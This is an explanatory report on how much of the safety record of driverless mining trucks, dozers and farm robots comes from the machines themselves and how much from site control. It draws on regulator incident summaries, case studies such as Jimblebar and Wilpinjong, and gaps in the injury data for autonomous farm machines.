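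Under the code, all staff on the site should receive general awareness training, and people with specific tasks should prove their competence before they start. When equipment or procedures change, the mine must consult the affected workers, retrain them as necessary and assess them again. Haight and Burgess-Limerick still consider the code weak on human behaviour. Its list of the knowledge people need to assess the risks of an autonomous system omits an understanding of how humans act.

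An owner also has to maintain the roads and keep the map accurate every day. Leonida, in the trade magazine E&MJ in 2019, reports an example from Aidan Ayres, a mining consultant. On Monday, a driverless truck tips its loads at the edge of a stockpile. On Tuesday, the mine digs away the part of the stockpile where the truck had been tipping. If the stockpile reopens on Wednesday and nobody has surveyed the new edge, the truck could drive off it. A human driver would probably see that the ground had gone, but the driverless truck depends on the survey.

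In Pascoe's later study, *From truck driver to systems engineer* (2023), 25 employees at a Western Australian mine described the work that remained after the drivers left. Employees built the virtual model of the mine, cleared objects that the trucks had detected and called trucks in for loading. They also improvised in situations that the system's designers had not planned for. Some of what looks like competent driving in the safety record is therefore the work of people outside the truck.

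The owner can also suspend the whole fleet. In October 2018, an autonomous drill rig moving across a Western Australian pit hit a parked light vehicle. Nobody was hurt, and the mine took the rest of its autonomous fleet out of action while staff tested the hazard detection systems. Machines that share software can have the same fault, so even a minor collision may reveal a problem with all of them. Suspending the fleet prevents the fault from causing further harm while staff look for it.

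The owner's contribution is hard to quantify, but Bellanca and colleagues found problems with roads, equipment or surroundings in 77% of the US fatal accidents. An owner could correct many of these problems without replacing the drivers. A fair test of driverless trucks would therefore compare them with driven trucks at a mine that had received the same investment in roads, training and traffic control.

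### Mines whose layout defeated automation

Some mines have tried automation and given up. Haight and Burgess-Limerick visited an underground mine with a spiral main tunnel and ramps branching off at every level. Human operators could force a loader around the tight turns, sometimes scraping the wall. The automated loaders kept a safety margin, which would be an advantage in a wider tunnel, but here they stopped whenever they came too close to the rock. This made them impractical, and the mine ended the project before completing it.

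Other sites needed several attempts, and Northparkes succeeded only on its third. Production typically falls while a mine adapts to automated loaders, and people in the industry told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that a project needs firm support from senior management to survive this period.

Lack of space was also a problem at Maules Creek, an open-pit coal mine in New South Wales. Its owner, Whitehaven Coal, began operating six driverless Hitachi trucks commercially in March 2020. By June 2023 it had equipped 28 trucks, about 60% of the fleet, to run without drivers, according to International Mining. Keeping driven and driverless trucks apart caused congestion because the mine had few places to dump material. Coal production in the year to June 2023 was 15% lower than the year before.

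Congestion was not the only cause Whitehaven gave. Mining Review's *Driverless truck issues reduce coal production* reports that, for the March 2023 quarter, the company also blamed labour shortages and bad weather. When it later cancelled the trial, managing director Paul Flynn said that better access to skilled workers had influenced the decision, according to AMSJ's *Employer cancels driverless truck plan at coal mine*. Whitehaven might have continued the trial at a roomier mine, but automation is less attractive at any site when drivers are cheaper or easier to find. Mining Monthly's *Automation disappoints for Whitehaven* reports that output from a Caterpillar system at the company's Daunia mine in Queensland has also been disappointing, so its difficulties may not all come from one cramped site.

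These failures matter for the safety record because unsuitable mines drop out of it. The Western Australian code warns that automation "may not be suitable for some sites" and that its benefits are clearest in bulk mining, which is large-scale and continuous. Tony Cutler, a haul road specialist, told Leonida in 2019 that most autonomous haulage so far had been at mines specifically designed for it. Comparing mines with and without driverless trucks therefore partly means comparing good layouts with bad ones, a difference that exists before the trucks start running.

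The bias should shrink as more companies convert existing mines, which Cutler expected to become the usual approach. If the safety record stays as good at these older sites, more of the gain can be attributed to the machine. But owners will presumably convert their most suitable mines first.

### What the machine contributes

There is still a substantial case that the machine itself contributes to the gain. A driverless truck doesn't get tired near the end of a night shift, and it follows its assigned speed and route every time. Leonida reports that driverless trucks usually run faster than those with drivers, so their advantage doesn't come simply from driving slowly.

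Human lapses are common enough for this consistency to matter. At Jimblebar, a driver's lack of awareness was the most frequent hazard in incidents involving driven trucks, accounting for 140 of the 566. In the US deaths that Bellanca and colleagues studied, seven of the eight fatal collisions between vehicles began with someone losing awareness of what was happening around them.

Rule-breaking is even more common in the US data, where someone had failed to follow a policy or procedure in 84% of the fatal accidents. These failures include breaches of traffic rules, which a driverless truck should commit much less often. Software would not have prevented all of them, because they also include poor maintenance, missed inspections and inadequate roadside banks, which are still people's responsibility at an autonomous mine.

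The 84% overlaps with the 77% of accidents that had a problem with the site or equipment, and at least 61% of accidents must have had both. In many of those cases, either a more obedient driver or a better road might have prevented the death, so the two percentages should not be added together or treated as separate shares of the blame.

The best evidence that driverless trucks drive more steadily comes from crushers. A truck has to reverse into a narrow bay to tip its ore, and drivers at Jimblebar hit the crusher 24 times, or about 41 times per million hours. They misjudged the width, were talking on the radio or couldn't see through the dust. The driverless trucks had one recorded crusher incident, or about two per million hours, in which a rock fell from a tray. The difference is extremely unlikely to be due to chance. Segregation and simpler traffic don't explain it well either, because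 the crusher stays in one place and usually no other vehicle is involved.

Even this comparison has a serious weakness. Ayres told Leonida that mines commonly keep driven trucks on ore and start their driverless fleet on waste rock, which goes to a dump rather than the crusher. If Jimblebar did this, its driverless trucks had fewer chances to hit the crusher in each hour of work. A rate per visit to the crusher would be much better than a rate per hour, but Pascoe and colleagues don't give the number of visits each kind of truck made.

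The machine's precision also depends on its surroundings staying the same. Driverless trucks could follow a fixed lane into the crusher, but waste dumps constantly change shape. Driverless trucks at Jimblebar reversed into piles of material seven times. The trucks do drive steadily, but part of the value of that steadiness comes from working in a narrow operating domain.

Experience in Canada suggests that this domain can widen. In 2012, Suncor, an oil sands company, began trials to find out whether trucks proven in deserts could cope with northern Alberta, where winters are severe and the ground turns soft in summer. It made ice rinks and mud puddles for the trucks to cross. By 2019, one of its mines had run entirely on driverless trucks for about a year. Anne Marie Toutant, a Suncor vice president, described the mine's safety performance as strong, but Leonida's report of her talk includes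 no incident rates.

On soft ground at Suncor, the trucks dug deeper and deeper ruts because they followed exactly the same path. Suncor and the trucks' manufacturer changed the software so that the trucks could vary their route, whereas another owner might have sent out a grader. The software change is good evidence that a better machine can replace some of the work done on the site, but Suncor still controlled the land, trained the staff and started the trucks in a separate part of the operation.

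### A comparison that would separate the causes

None of the published comparisons separates the four sources of improvement. The Rio Tinto and BHP figures compare different mines, and the Jimblebar study doesn't divide its truck hours by road or task. The 71% lower rate of contact with other machines at Jimblebar could therefore come from better driving, simpler traffic or easier routes.

A mine could learn much more about the source of the gain by making the changes one at a time. It could first improve the roads and move light vehicles onto separate ones, with drivers still in the trucks. After a year, it could have the traffic software direct those trucks, and a year later make them driverless on the same routes. Any further fall in collisions at the last step would be mainly due to the change in driving. The mine would also need to count collisions separately from the people involved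 in them, because empty cabs reduce the number of people involved even if the software drives no more safely.

This would not require an enormous fleet. At Jimblebar's rate for driven trucks, 40 trucks each working 6,000 hours a year would have about 55 contacts with other machines in that time. If one of the changes halved that number, the difference would be too large to dismiss as chance. The same method would not work for deaths, because they are far too rare.

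A quicker test is to compare driven and driverless trucks within a mixed fleet. If both kinds use the same roads and traffic software and carry the same loads, the difference between their collision rates would come almost entirely from the driving. Underground, a mine could compare autonomous loaders with remote-controlled ones in the same closed tunnels, where neither kind has anyone aboard or nearby.

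Nobody appears to have published any of these comparisons. Whitehaven may have the data for a reverse test, because it planned to put drivers back in all its trucks at Maules Creek in early 2024. The pit and many of its roads were presumably much the same afterwards, so a rise in collisions would suggest that the safety gain had come from the machines, while an unchanged rate would suggest that it had come from the site. The company does not seem to have released collision rates from before or after the planned change.

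## What goes wrong on controlled sites?

Most incidents that regulators describe on controlled sites begin with something outside the truck. The best public record is from Western Australia and covers 53 incidents involving autonomous haul trucks. In 18 of them, a human-driven vehicle entered a truck's permission line, and in ten, a truck lost traction on a wet road. The rest include mistakes about whether a truck was paused or under manual control, and at least two cases where every part of the system worked as designed.

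### The 53 Western Australian incidents

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* gives totals for only two kinds of incident. The table lists each with the site condition that failed.

| Site condition that gave way | What happened | Number | Worst reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation, or the site-aware vehicles that replace it | A driven vehicle entered a truck's permission line | 18 | Seven collisions, at least one with minor injuries |
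| Narrow operating domain | A truck lost traction on a wet road | 10 | One truck rolled onto its side; two collisions between trucks |
| Owner control in some cases, none in others | Everything else, from mode errors to a lightning strike | 25 | Two workers narrowly avoided moving trucks |

Failures of owner control are hard to count because mine owners seldom lose control. More often, they could have prevented an incident but didn't act in time, so many of the 28 incidents in the first two rows are also failures of owner control.

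Regulators write these summaries to warn other mines, not to measure risk. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 14 August 2026* (2026) describes four of the 54 incidents reported that week. In Western Australia, WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Incident Summary November 2025 edition* (2025) offers only a "brief overview" of events. If officials prefer to publicise unusual incidents, the 53 cases will overrepresent them. The cases are more useful for understanding how things go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

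Information about incidents also isn't shared reliably between states. When Australia's Mining Monthly asked about an autonomous truck incident at Goonyella, a Queensland coal mine, Western Australia's regulator said it had too little information to comment. Readers can also mistake old cases for new ones. For example, the NSW Resources Regulator's *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025) includes a Western Australian collision from August 2014.

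### An intersection that existed only in the software

During a night shift, a truck and a water cart collided at an intersection that nobody had marked on the ground. A control room operator had directed the truck to turn right and drive round a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket.

A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for monitoring the truck's path but, according to WorkSafe WA, was not fully aware of where the truck was going. The driver tried to get out of the way after realising that the truck was about to cross in front. The truck was travelling at about 11 metres per second and detected the cart too late to stop. The driver had minor injuries and the truck was badly damaged.

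The regional count lists this accident as a driven vehicle entering a truck's path, which is a little unfair to the driver, because the truck turned across the cart's route at a junction the driver could not see. WorkSafe WA found fault with the mine's process for planning roads and assigning them in the control system. A mine could prevent this kind of accident fairly cheaply by keeping each new road closed in the software until someone confirms that the markings are in place.

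An autonomous machine's map can also be wrong even when the site is correctly marked. In May 2018, someone incorrectly updated the boundary for an autonomous drill rig. The rig drove past a line of cones into an area where people were operating another drill. Workers saw it and called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from the other machine. An attentive driver would have stopped at the cones, but the rig was following the boundary in its software.

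Some areas stay open to driverless machines unless a person closes them. At Jimblebar, people in light vehicles had to lock an active mining area in the software to keep driverless trucks out. When they forgot or didn't press the button properly, the trucks drove in.

Keeping the map accurate takes concentration, which is hard to maintain in a control room. Staff told researchers that routine requests for access to the site interrupted them while they built the virtual roads. One researcher, Chirgwin, saw controllers work for up to six hours without a break, and sometimes for a whole shift, because nobody could replace them. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* describes a vicious circle in which the shortage of controllers increases the workload, people burn out, and the shortage gets worse.

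### Screens and over-trust

Site-aware vehicles show their drivers where autonomous trucks are but put no barrier between them, and drivers sometimes misread the display. In June 2019, the driver of another water cart approached an intersection at night with a light tower shining into the windscreen. Unable to see the junction properly, the driver checked the map display, misread an autonomous truck's position and stopped three metres from the truck.

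In January 2015, a light vehicle driver couldn't find an approaching truck's permission line on the screen and zoomed out to look for it. By then the truck's headlights were turning towards the vehicle, and the two stopped 5 to 10 metres apart. A month earlier, a driver had come within about four metres of a truck while concentrating on a screen. The screen was meant to warn the driver, but it was mounted between the front seats, so reading it meant looking away from the road.

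Better screens would not have helped with the near miss of January 2018, when a light vehicle passed less than 10 metres in front of a turning haul truck. The light vehicle's driver did not report it. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* suggests that the driver probably saw the truck and trusted it to stop. That is a guess, but a reasonable one, because a haul truck is hard to miss at that distance.

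If the guess is right, the trucks' reliability can itself create a danger. A driver who has watched them stop a hundred times may decide that giving way is unnecessary. The mine then loses a layer of protection without anyone intending it, and the loss may go unnoticed as long as the trucks keep stopping.

Autonomous trucks can't always stop in time. The white paper describes a driver cutting in front of a truck that then loses traction as a plausible way for someone to die. A collision in March 2016 came close to this. A water cart operator who was wetting part of a pit saw an autonomous truck on the screen, judged that there was enough room and drove onto an active haul road. The truck braked, its wheels locked and the two vehicles collided. The summary does not explain why the wheels locked, but water on the road is an obvious possibility.

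### Why wet roads are difficult for driverless trucks

A driver can see water shining on a ramp, notice a water cart leaving the ramp and feel the tyres begin to slip. A driverless truck's lidar and radar detect solid objects but don't measure how slippery the road ahead is. The truck can respond only after it has started sliding, when its wheels slip or it begins to leave its lane.

The difference in stopping distance can be very large. For a truck braking on a downhill slope of angle *θ*, the distance is roughly

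*d* = *v*² / [2*g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*)],

where *v* is its speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *μ* is the friction between tyre and road. Suppose that *μ* is 0.5 when the road is dry and 0.2 when it is wet. These are illustrative values, not measurements from a mine. On a 7-degree ramp at 47 km/h, the truck would need about 23 metres to stop in the dry and 113 metres in the wet. Slowing it to 25 km/h would reduce the wet distance to about 32 metres. If *μ* fell below 0.12, the brakes could not stop the truck at any speed.

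This is why controllers set temporary speed zones, where the software slows every truck, when someone in the pit reports a wet road. Replacing the drivers leaves fewer people on the road to notice these conditions. A mine that once had 40 drivers feeling the surface through their seats may now depend on whether a grader operator calls in.

An incident in July 2017 involved the same speed and slope as the example. An empty truck was coming down a curved ramp when its rear wheels lost traction. It braked to 9 km/h while staying in its lane, then left its planned path, which triggered harder braking. It slid left and stopped against a windrow, a bank of earth along the road's edge, nine seconds after the slide began. Investigators thought the mine had put too much water on the ramp, and an analysis of the truck's data concluded that the truck had "operated as designed".

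The design of autonomous trucks may be part of the problem. Stopping is the safest response to most faults, but braking hard during a slide can use up the remaining grip. In February 2016, a truck slid out of its lane on a freshly watered road, recovered and stayed in the lane for about 45 metres. When it drifted out again, the system braked heavily, and the truck slid about another 20 metres, stopping about four metres outside the lane. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* questions whether emergency braking was the best response but does not test an alternative.

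The worst of the slides described happened in May 2018, when a truck on a waste ramp turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side as it went from wet ground to dry. No driver was hurt because the cab was empty.

These incidents show how much driverless trucks depend on the site. They don't prove that driverless trucks handle wet roads worse than trucks with drivers, because those slide too and nobody seems to have published comparable rates for the two. Rain can also affect what the sensors detect. *Scenarios Engineering driven Autonomous Transportation in Open-Pit Mines* (2024) lists heavy rainfall among the conditions that impair the perception of autonomous mining trucks, and warns of frequent misdetections.

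Some of the water on mine roads is sprayed there to keep dust down, so the same owner controls how wet a ramp gets and how fast the trucks descend it. In principle, if the system tracks the water cart's position, the software could slow the trucks wherever the cart has just been, instead of waiting for someone to report a wet road.

### Two trucks that were only paused

The near miss in which two trucks drove off as operators were about to board them happened on 29 December 2019. After the communications trailer failed, staff mistakenly believed that the trucks themselves had lost contact and could not restart, so they sent the operators to drive them away and deactivated the other vehicles in the area. The software was holding the trucks in exception mode only because those other vehicles had lost contact.

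When someone deactivated the last of them, the trucks resumed their previous command, sounded their horns twice and moved forward. One operator got into the cab of one truck, braked and switched it to manual. The other operator got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

Neither operator had noticed the lights that showed the trucks' mode. DMIRS thought that earlier communication problems might have made people less alert to danger, because stopped trucks had become a familiar nuisance. It also objected that staff could override functions meant to be critical safety controls. The trucks did not detect that anyone was about to climb aboard.

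DMIRS told mines to train workers better and to define safe states that workers could recognise in the field. It also asked mines to consider moving stranded trucks by remote control. This seems the stronger remedy because nobody would then have to stand beside a truck and interpret its lights.

The case also shows that short incident summaries can mislead. According to the original summary, the two trucks had lost communication. DMIRS corrected this in a fuller report almost 17 months after the event. Anyone classifying incidents from the summary alone would have blamed the radio link, but the greater danger came from what people believed about the trucks.

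Mode errors can also happen inside the cab. In June 2014, a driver calibrating an autonomous truck accidentally switched it to manual, and fifteen seconds later the truck ran up onto a windrow.

### One supervisor and three dozers

The best-documented case comes from Wilpinjong, a coal mine in New South Wales owned by Peabody Energy. The mine used semi-autonomous bulldozers to push rock and soil off the coal. An operator at a control station drove each dozer through its first push by remote control. The dozer then repeated the push by itself up to 12 times before the operator had to reconnect. Each dozer worked in its own strip, or slot, within a zone about 300 metres long.

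A manually operated excavator also had to work in the zone, cleaning up behind the dozers. The mine's rules required a windrow between the excavator and any active slot. The excavator had no collision avoidance system, and a damaged sensor had disabled its separate positioning unit, so neither the dozers nor their supervisor could locate it electronically. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) reconstructs the collision on 27 May 2019.

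After a meal break, the excavator's operator talked about the afternoon's work with the trainee supervising the dozers and the trainee's instructor, but they did not discuss where each dozer was working. Afterwards, the excavator's operator thought all three dozers had moved to the southern end of the zone, but one was still in slot 16, further north.

At about 1.30 pm, the operator began working along the rock face from the north, behind a windrow that ended just before slot 16. Piled-up material hid the dozer there. The trainee was looking at a different dozer, which had stopped and needed attention. The main screen showed views from the four cameras on whichever dozer the supervisor selected, with smaller views from the others at the side. An overhead camera could have shown the whole area, but nobody had reset it, and it shared a screen with another program.

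The excavator moved past the end of the windrow just as the dozer was reversing at about 7 km/h. The dozer hit it, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways into the base of the rock face, and struck it several more times while continuing toward its programmed position. The excavator operator radioed for help, but the call failed because of radio traffic and the choice of channel. According to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and manned excavator* (2019), the operator had no other way to stop the dozer from inside the excavator. The dozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first impact, when its software registered that its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The operator was unhurt but needed rescuing because the collision had damaged the excavator's ladder.

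The trainee was looking at the wrong screen, but attending to the dozer that had stopped was part of the job, and people are poor at watching for rare events on a row of small pictures. The other dozer hit the excavator even though an instructor was also in the control station.

The mine's risk assessment had already listed collision avoidance equipment as a possible addition to the windrow, but the mine judged that fitting it was not reasonably practicable. The number of semi-autonomous dozers grew from one in 2015 to four in 2018, and the assessment did not address whether the extra movements called for stronger protection.

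After the collision, the mine fitted equipment that triggers an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre and stops the dozer at 20 metres. A dozer travelling at 7 km/h takes about ten seconds to cover 20 metres, so this would probably have prevented the accident. Everyone entering the zone must also carry a device that can stop every semi-autonomous dozer within 400 metres.

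According to the regulator's report, the mine no longer needs windrows inside the zone. People had failed to maintain the windrows, but without them everyone's safety depends on positioning equipment, and the excavator's positioning unit was broken on the day of the collision. The mine's new pre-start checks are therefore essential.

### Collisions between driverless machines

Autonomous trucks also hit each other. In the two wet-road collisions, in March 2019 and February 2020, both trucks were autonomous and no one was at risk of injury. In February 2019, a truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed into a parked one, reportedly after losing and regaining its wi-fi connection. The company's chief executive, Elizabeth Gaines, denied that the autonomous system had failed, according to *Not so autonomous*, an article on the trade site Mining.com. *Human Aspects of Automation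 and New Technology in Mining* casts doubt on her denial, and notes that the collision could have been serious if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the truck.

More recently, two of Rio Tinto's driverless trains derailed within weeks of each other in 2024, according to AMSJ's *Two driverless heavy vehicles crash within weeks*. One of them ran into stationary wagons about 80 kilometres from Karratha, in Western Australia, on 13 May, damaging 22 wagons and three locomotives. Rio Tinto said that nobody was in the immediate vicinity, while the Mining and Energy Union claimed that five people were working further down the line, as OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment* reports. Both statements could be true, but neither includes the workers' distance from the crash, so it is unclear how close it came to hurting someone.

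### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In October 2018, an autonomous truck stopped on a ramp, and the mine set up a single lane for other trucks to pass it. A worker started the stopped truck and drove it up the ramp manually. Its system took some time to begin broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab alerted the driver to the delay. Another autonomous truck was approaching from behind, where the driver couldn't see it, and the two collided in the passing lane even though every component had worked as intended.

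Conventional risk analysis can easily miss an accident like this. In a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), engineers ask how each component could fail, what would happen and how serious that would be. The positioning system on the ramp started later than the driver assumed, but it did not fail, so it would pass this analysis.

Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, to look for unsafe instructions instead of broken parts. They first decide which losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controller gets back. For every instruction, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, give it in the wrong circumstances or at the wrong time, or continue it for too long. Finally, they look for reasons why a person or program might make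 one of these errors, such as having wrong information about what a machine is doing.

Here is how the method might describe four of the accidents and near misses.

| Instruction | When it becomes unsafe | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Open a new road in the software | Before anyone has marked it on the ground | Confirmation from the pit |
| Deactivate a vehicle that is out of contact | While someone is beside a paused truck | The reason the truck has paused |
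| Drive a recovered truck away | Before it broadcasts its position | A signal that broadcasting has begun |
| Stop a reversing dozer | When nobody gives the instruction in time | The excavator's location |

The first three instructions are sensible at other times, so checking the equipment for faults would not expose the danger. At Wilpinjong a sensor had failed, but repairing it would not have given the excavator's operator a way to stop the dozer.

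Such a table is much easier to fill in after an accident than before one. In *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*, Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues tried STPA and three other methods in one-day workshops, each with eight or nine people from the industry. One workshop dealt with autonomous haulage, and the others with underground coal cutting and a remote-controlled processing plant. Participants found an ordinary hazard review the most useful for identifying threats, but gave the highest overall rating to SAfER, a method that examines the different ways people might respond to a situation, including guessing, copying a colleague or forgetting to act.

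Hassall and colleagues concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining parts of several, starting with an STPA-style diagram. The trial relied heavily on participants' opinions and used hypothetical sites, so it couldn't show which method would prevent the most accidents. The main evidence for STPA is how well it fits accidents that have already happened. A mine could test it more convincingly by using it to analyse a new haulage system before work starts, then comparing the predicted dangers with the first few years of incident reports.

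## What do farms show, where the site is less controlled?

There is no usable injury rate for driverless machines on farms, which should otherwise be a good place to learn whether such machines stay safe on less controlled sites. A California advisory committee examined autonomous tractors for a year and found almost no hard data on injuries, in the state or abroad, according to Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback*.

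How growers use the machines is more informative. Near Hopland, in northern California, six robots move through about 80 hectares of organic vineyard after dark, shining ultraviolet light on the vines to suppress mildew. Each weighs about 400 kilograms, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and sprayer, and a person in the field controls them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Working at night gives the vineyard some of the protection that a mine gets from using gates, radio and separate roads to keep people away from its trucks.

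### A field compared with a pit

Autonomy is easier in a field in some ways, because tractors usually work slowly and there is little other traffic. Salah Issa, a farm safety specialist, notes in the University of Illinois' *Automated agricultural machinery requires new approaches to ensuring safety* that erratic drivers are less of a problem in fields than on city roads.

He still considers farming the more complex environment, because city roads have a regular structure and markings. A farm machine has to cope with trees, rocks, ditches, holes, and people and animals that appear suddenly. The mix depends on the crop, the land and the weather. The crop also grows, so by summer leaves may block a camera that could see over the plants in spring. The tractor may then be operating outside the conditions it was designed for, even though the field's boundary and the planned passes haven't changed.

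*Highly automated agricultural vehicles*, by the German occupational safety body KAN, treats the farmyard and the field as different work environments. Children, visitors and delivery drivers are more likely to be in the yard. A farmer can therefore keep the operational design domain much narrower by driving the tractor to the field manually and switching to autonomous mode at the field gate.

Keeping people away from machines is harder on farms than in mines, because many farm jobs need people close to the machine. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau, which represents growers, told Rice Farming that for many types of work "you need to have people around". Manufacturers design some harvesting and picking robots to share space with workers. A mine planner can move a meal room away from a haul road, but pickers have to work where the fruit is, on foot, often bent over or half hidden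 by leaves, and normally without a transmitter.

Farms also have people on them who aren't at work. Many farming families live beside their fields, and a child can wander into one with no gate to pass and no safety training. Where a public path crosses the land, the farmer may have no right to close it. According to KAN's *Driverless*, German experts met in February 2025 to agree on principles for driverless field machines, meant to protect third parties as well as workers.

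Owner control is weaker on farms mainly because they have so few staff. In NorthBay biz's *Rise of the machine*, a supplier of vineyard robots says that one operator with a tablet can run up to six machines at once, day and night, over a mobile or satellite internet connection. A mine controller looks after about 25 trucks, but does that job full-time and has far more help. If the only person supervising six robots is also mending a pump, nobody else is watching the robots.

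A farmer's freedom to alter the machine could even make it less safe. At the California committee's first meeting, Yancy Yap, a safety engineer at Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, asked how anyone could review a tractor whose lidar and cameras came from different manufacturers. Each part might have passed its own tests without anyone testing them together. John Shutske, a farm safety specialist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, expected farmers' right to repair their own equipment to become a bigger issue as tractors become autonomous, but without clear examples he found it hard to say how mixed systems would work in the field, according to Agri-Pulse's *California weighs benefit of standards, proxy data in autonomous agriculture*.

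Farmworkers could supply some of the missing knowledge. Hernan Hernandez, who runs a foundation for California farmworkers, has argued that people who have worked the same fields for decades know the terrain exactly and should help design the technology. Western Australia's mining code already includes an instruction for mines to consult affected workers when equipment changes. In California's wine country, a labour coalition that includes farmworkers complained to NorthBay biz that wineries and robot makers had not begun a two-way conversation.

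### Slow speeds and person detection

Farms are less controlled than mines, so an autonomous farm machine depends more on moving slowly, detecting people, stopping for them and waiting for a person to confirm that it can continue.

Low speed is the simplest of these protections. A machine travelling at speed *v* needs a distance of roughly

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop, where *t* is the time it takes to detect someone and start braking, and *a* is its deceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that *t* is one second and *a* is 2 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, the machine needs 42 metres. At 20 km/h it needs about 13 metres, and at 8 km/h only 3.5. On open ground, almost any sensor can see that far. In a tall crop, someone stepping out from between two rows may be visible for only the last metre or two, and the machine would have to slow to about 3 km/h to stop within 1.1 metres.

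A light machine also does less damage if it fails to stop. But Shutske argues in his presentation to the California committee, *Evidence of Safety in Autonomous and Highly-Automated Agricultural Machines*, that even a company that thinks contact with a 100-pound robot is harmless should document how it reached that conclusion.

Issa and Guy Roger Aby, a doctoral student, reviewed more than 60 academic papers on the safety of automated farm machines. Most dealt with perception, meaning how a machine senses and responds to obstacles. Only a few covered risk assessment, and a limited number covered human factors, such as how people and robots can work side by side. Issa was not surprised by the lack of work on risk, because most of the usual engineering methods need historical data, which doesn't yet exist for these machines.

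The review is better evidence of researchers' priorities than of how safe the machines are, and it would miss tests that manufacturers have not published. The imbalance is still striking because the accidents in mines suggest that roads, maps, screens and habits matter at least as much as sensors.

Issa and Aby found a trend towards combining several types of sensor, since each has its own weaknesses. Leaves can hide a person from a camera, and dust scatters a lidar's light. Radar works better in dust but gives a coarser picture. The vineyard robot supplier has added radar for heavier canopies, which suggests its earlier sensors were not enough there.

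Few public test results show how well autonomous machines detect people in crops and dust. Shutske cited a Carnegie Mellon University study of automated tractors in a Florida orange grove, which looked at close calls as well as successes. It confirmed that the tractors could accurately follow a path, detect obstacles and monitor themselves. This is encouraging, but Agri-Pulse's account doesn't include how often the tractors failed to detect a person. Results from one grove also can't establish how well the same sensors would detect someone kneeling under a vine or standing in the dust behind a plough.

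The mines' success with dust is only partly relevant to farms. Caterpillar's trucks stopped braking for dust clouds, so they had fewer false alarms. A farmer also needs to know how often a sensor misses a real person in the dust. Making a detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but can make it miss more people.

### Stopping for squirrels

False alarms matter because someone has to deal with each stop. Issa gives the example of a squirrel or bird that crosses in front of a machine and is gone a moment later. If the farmer isn't there, someone may have to go back, check the sensor and reset the machine.

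Remote confirmation lets the supervisor check the camera images and tell the machine to carry on without travelling to it. But if six machines each stop four times an hour, the supervisor has to make a decision every two and a half minutes. If only one stop in a thousand is for a person, that happens about once every 42 hours of work, and the supervisor could easily get into the habit of pressing "continue". The supervisor at Wilpinjong was watching only three bulldozers and, while attending to one that had stopped, missed the one that hit the excavator.

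Going out to the machine creates a different risk, because a farmer wiping mud off a sensor is standing beside a tractor that may only be paused. The two operators in Western Australia faced a similar risk when the haul trucks they were about to board drove off. The California committee listed unexpected start-ups among the risks to discuss. A good design would require someone to restart the machine deliberately after anyone has approached it, even if the original obstacle has gone.

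Published standards cover some of this. ISO 18497, revised in 2024, covers the safety of partly and fully autonomous farm machinery. ISO 25119 covers functional safety, which means designing and checking safety-related parts, such as brakes and sensors, over a wide range of conditions. Shutske regards such standards as essential but notes that start-ups find compliance harder than large manufacturers with dedicated teams do. The standards are also voluntary, and California's staff found no binding safety rules anywhere specific to self-propelled autonomous farm machines.

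### Who counts the injuries

Farming is dangerous even with ordinary machines. According to OSHwiki, a workplace safety encyclopedia, agriculture and forestry in Europe have averaged more than 500 registered deaths and 150,000 non-fatal accidents a year over a decade, with significant under-reporting. In the United States, *What about the Rest of Them?* (Weichelt, Scott and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to farm-related deaths that the national census of fatal occupational injuries does not capture. A census of deaths at work is poorly suited to counting deaths among bystanders, such as children playing in a field or walkers on a path, whom mines keep out altogether.

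Accident reports also seldom distinguish driverless tractors from ordinary ones, which California's committee saw as a major reason for the lack of data. Shutske told the committee that US systems had only recently changed to identify incidents involving farm robots. Before that, an injury caused by a driverless tractor could have been counted as an ordinary tractor accident.

It can be just as hard to find out how many machines are at work. In Mendocino County, which includes Hopland, the agricultural commissioner's office does not register or inspect them and keeps no inventory. It hears about new equipment from growers, public announcements and field days. The commissioner, Angela Godwin, could identify only the six vineyard robots with confidence. Another grower, on California's Central Coast, expanded its use of the same type of robot to more than 240 hectares in May 2026, but operating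 hours cannot be calculated from area alone.

Manufacturers presumably know how long their machines have run, but calculating an injury rate also requires a reliable count of injuries. A company that reports no injuries from its farm machines may well be right, but outsiders have nothing to compare the claim with. Driverless tractors are absent from official injury statistics, so those statistics can't be used to support the claim or to show that the machines are dangerous.

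Researchers have been trying to fix this since at least 2022, when specialists discussed the safety of farm robots at a workshop called SAFER AG. *Occupational Safety Research Needs in the Field of Robotics and Autonomous Machines* (2025) reports the findings of the workshop's occupational safety group. The group named logistical barriers, intellectual property concerns, long timelines and a lack of funding as obstacles to research. Its priorities were to study how machines interact with people and everything else around them, to study what happens when workplaces adopt automation, and to set up a system for tracking harmful events.

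The group wanted such a system to track exposure too. That would make it possible to calculate an injury rate, but it depends on companies sharing records they may regard as trade secrets. Shutske and his colleagues have suggested a compromise in which companies pool anonymous data by type of work and sensor, such as lidar on tractors that are tilling. A buyer could then learn how well the technology works without learning which company had the worst results.

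### What the machine met

Shutske presented his case to the California committee on 26 March 2025, and the committee received his papers among the documents for its main meeting on 8 and 9 May. He accepts that thousands of hours without an injury are a start, but argues that the next question is "What did machine see over those operating hours?" Investigators need to know which situations the machine encountered, how its safety functions performed, whether there were close calls, and whether the difficult conditions in the record resembled real ones.

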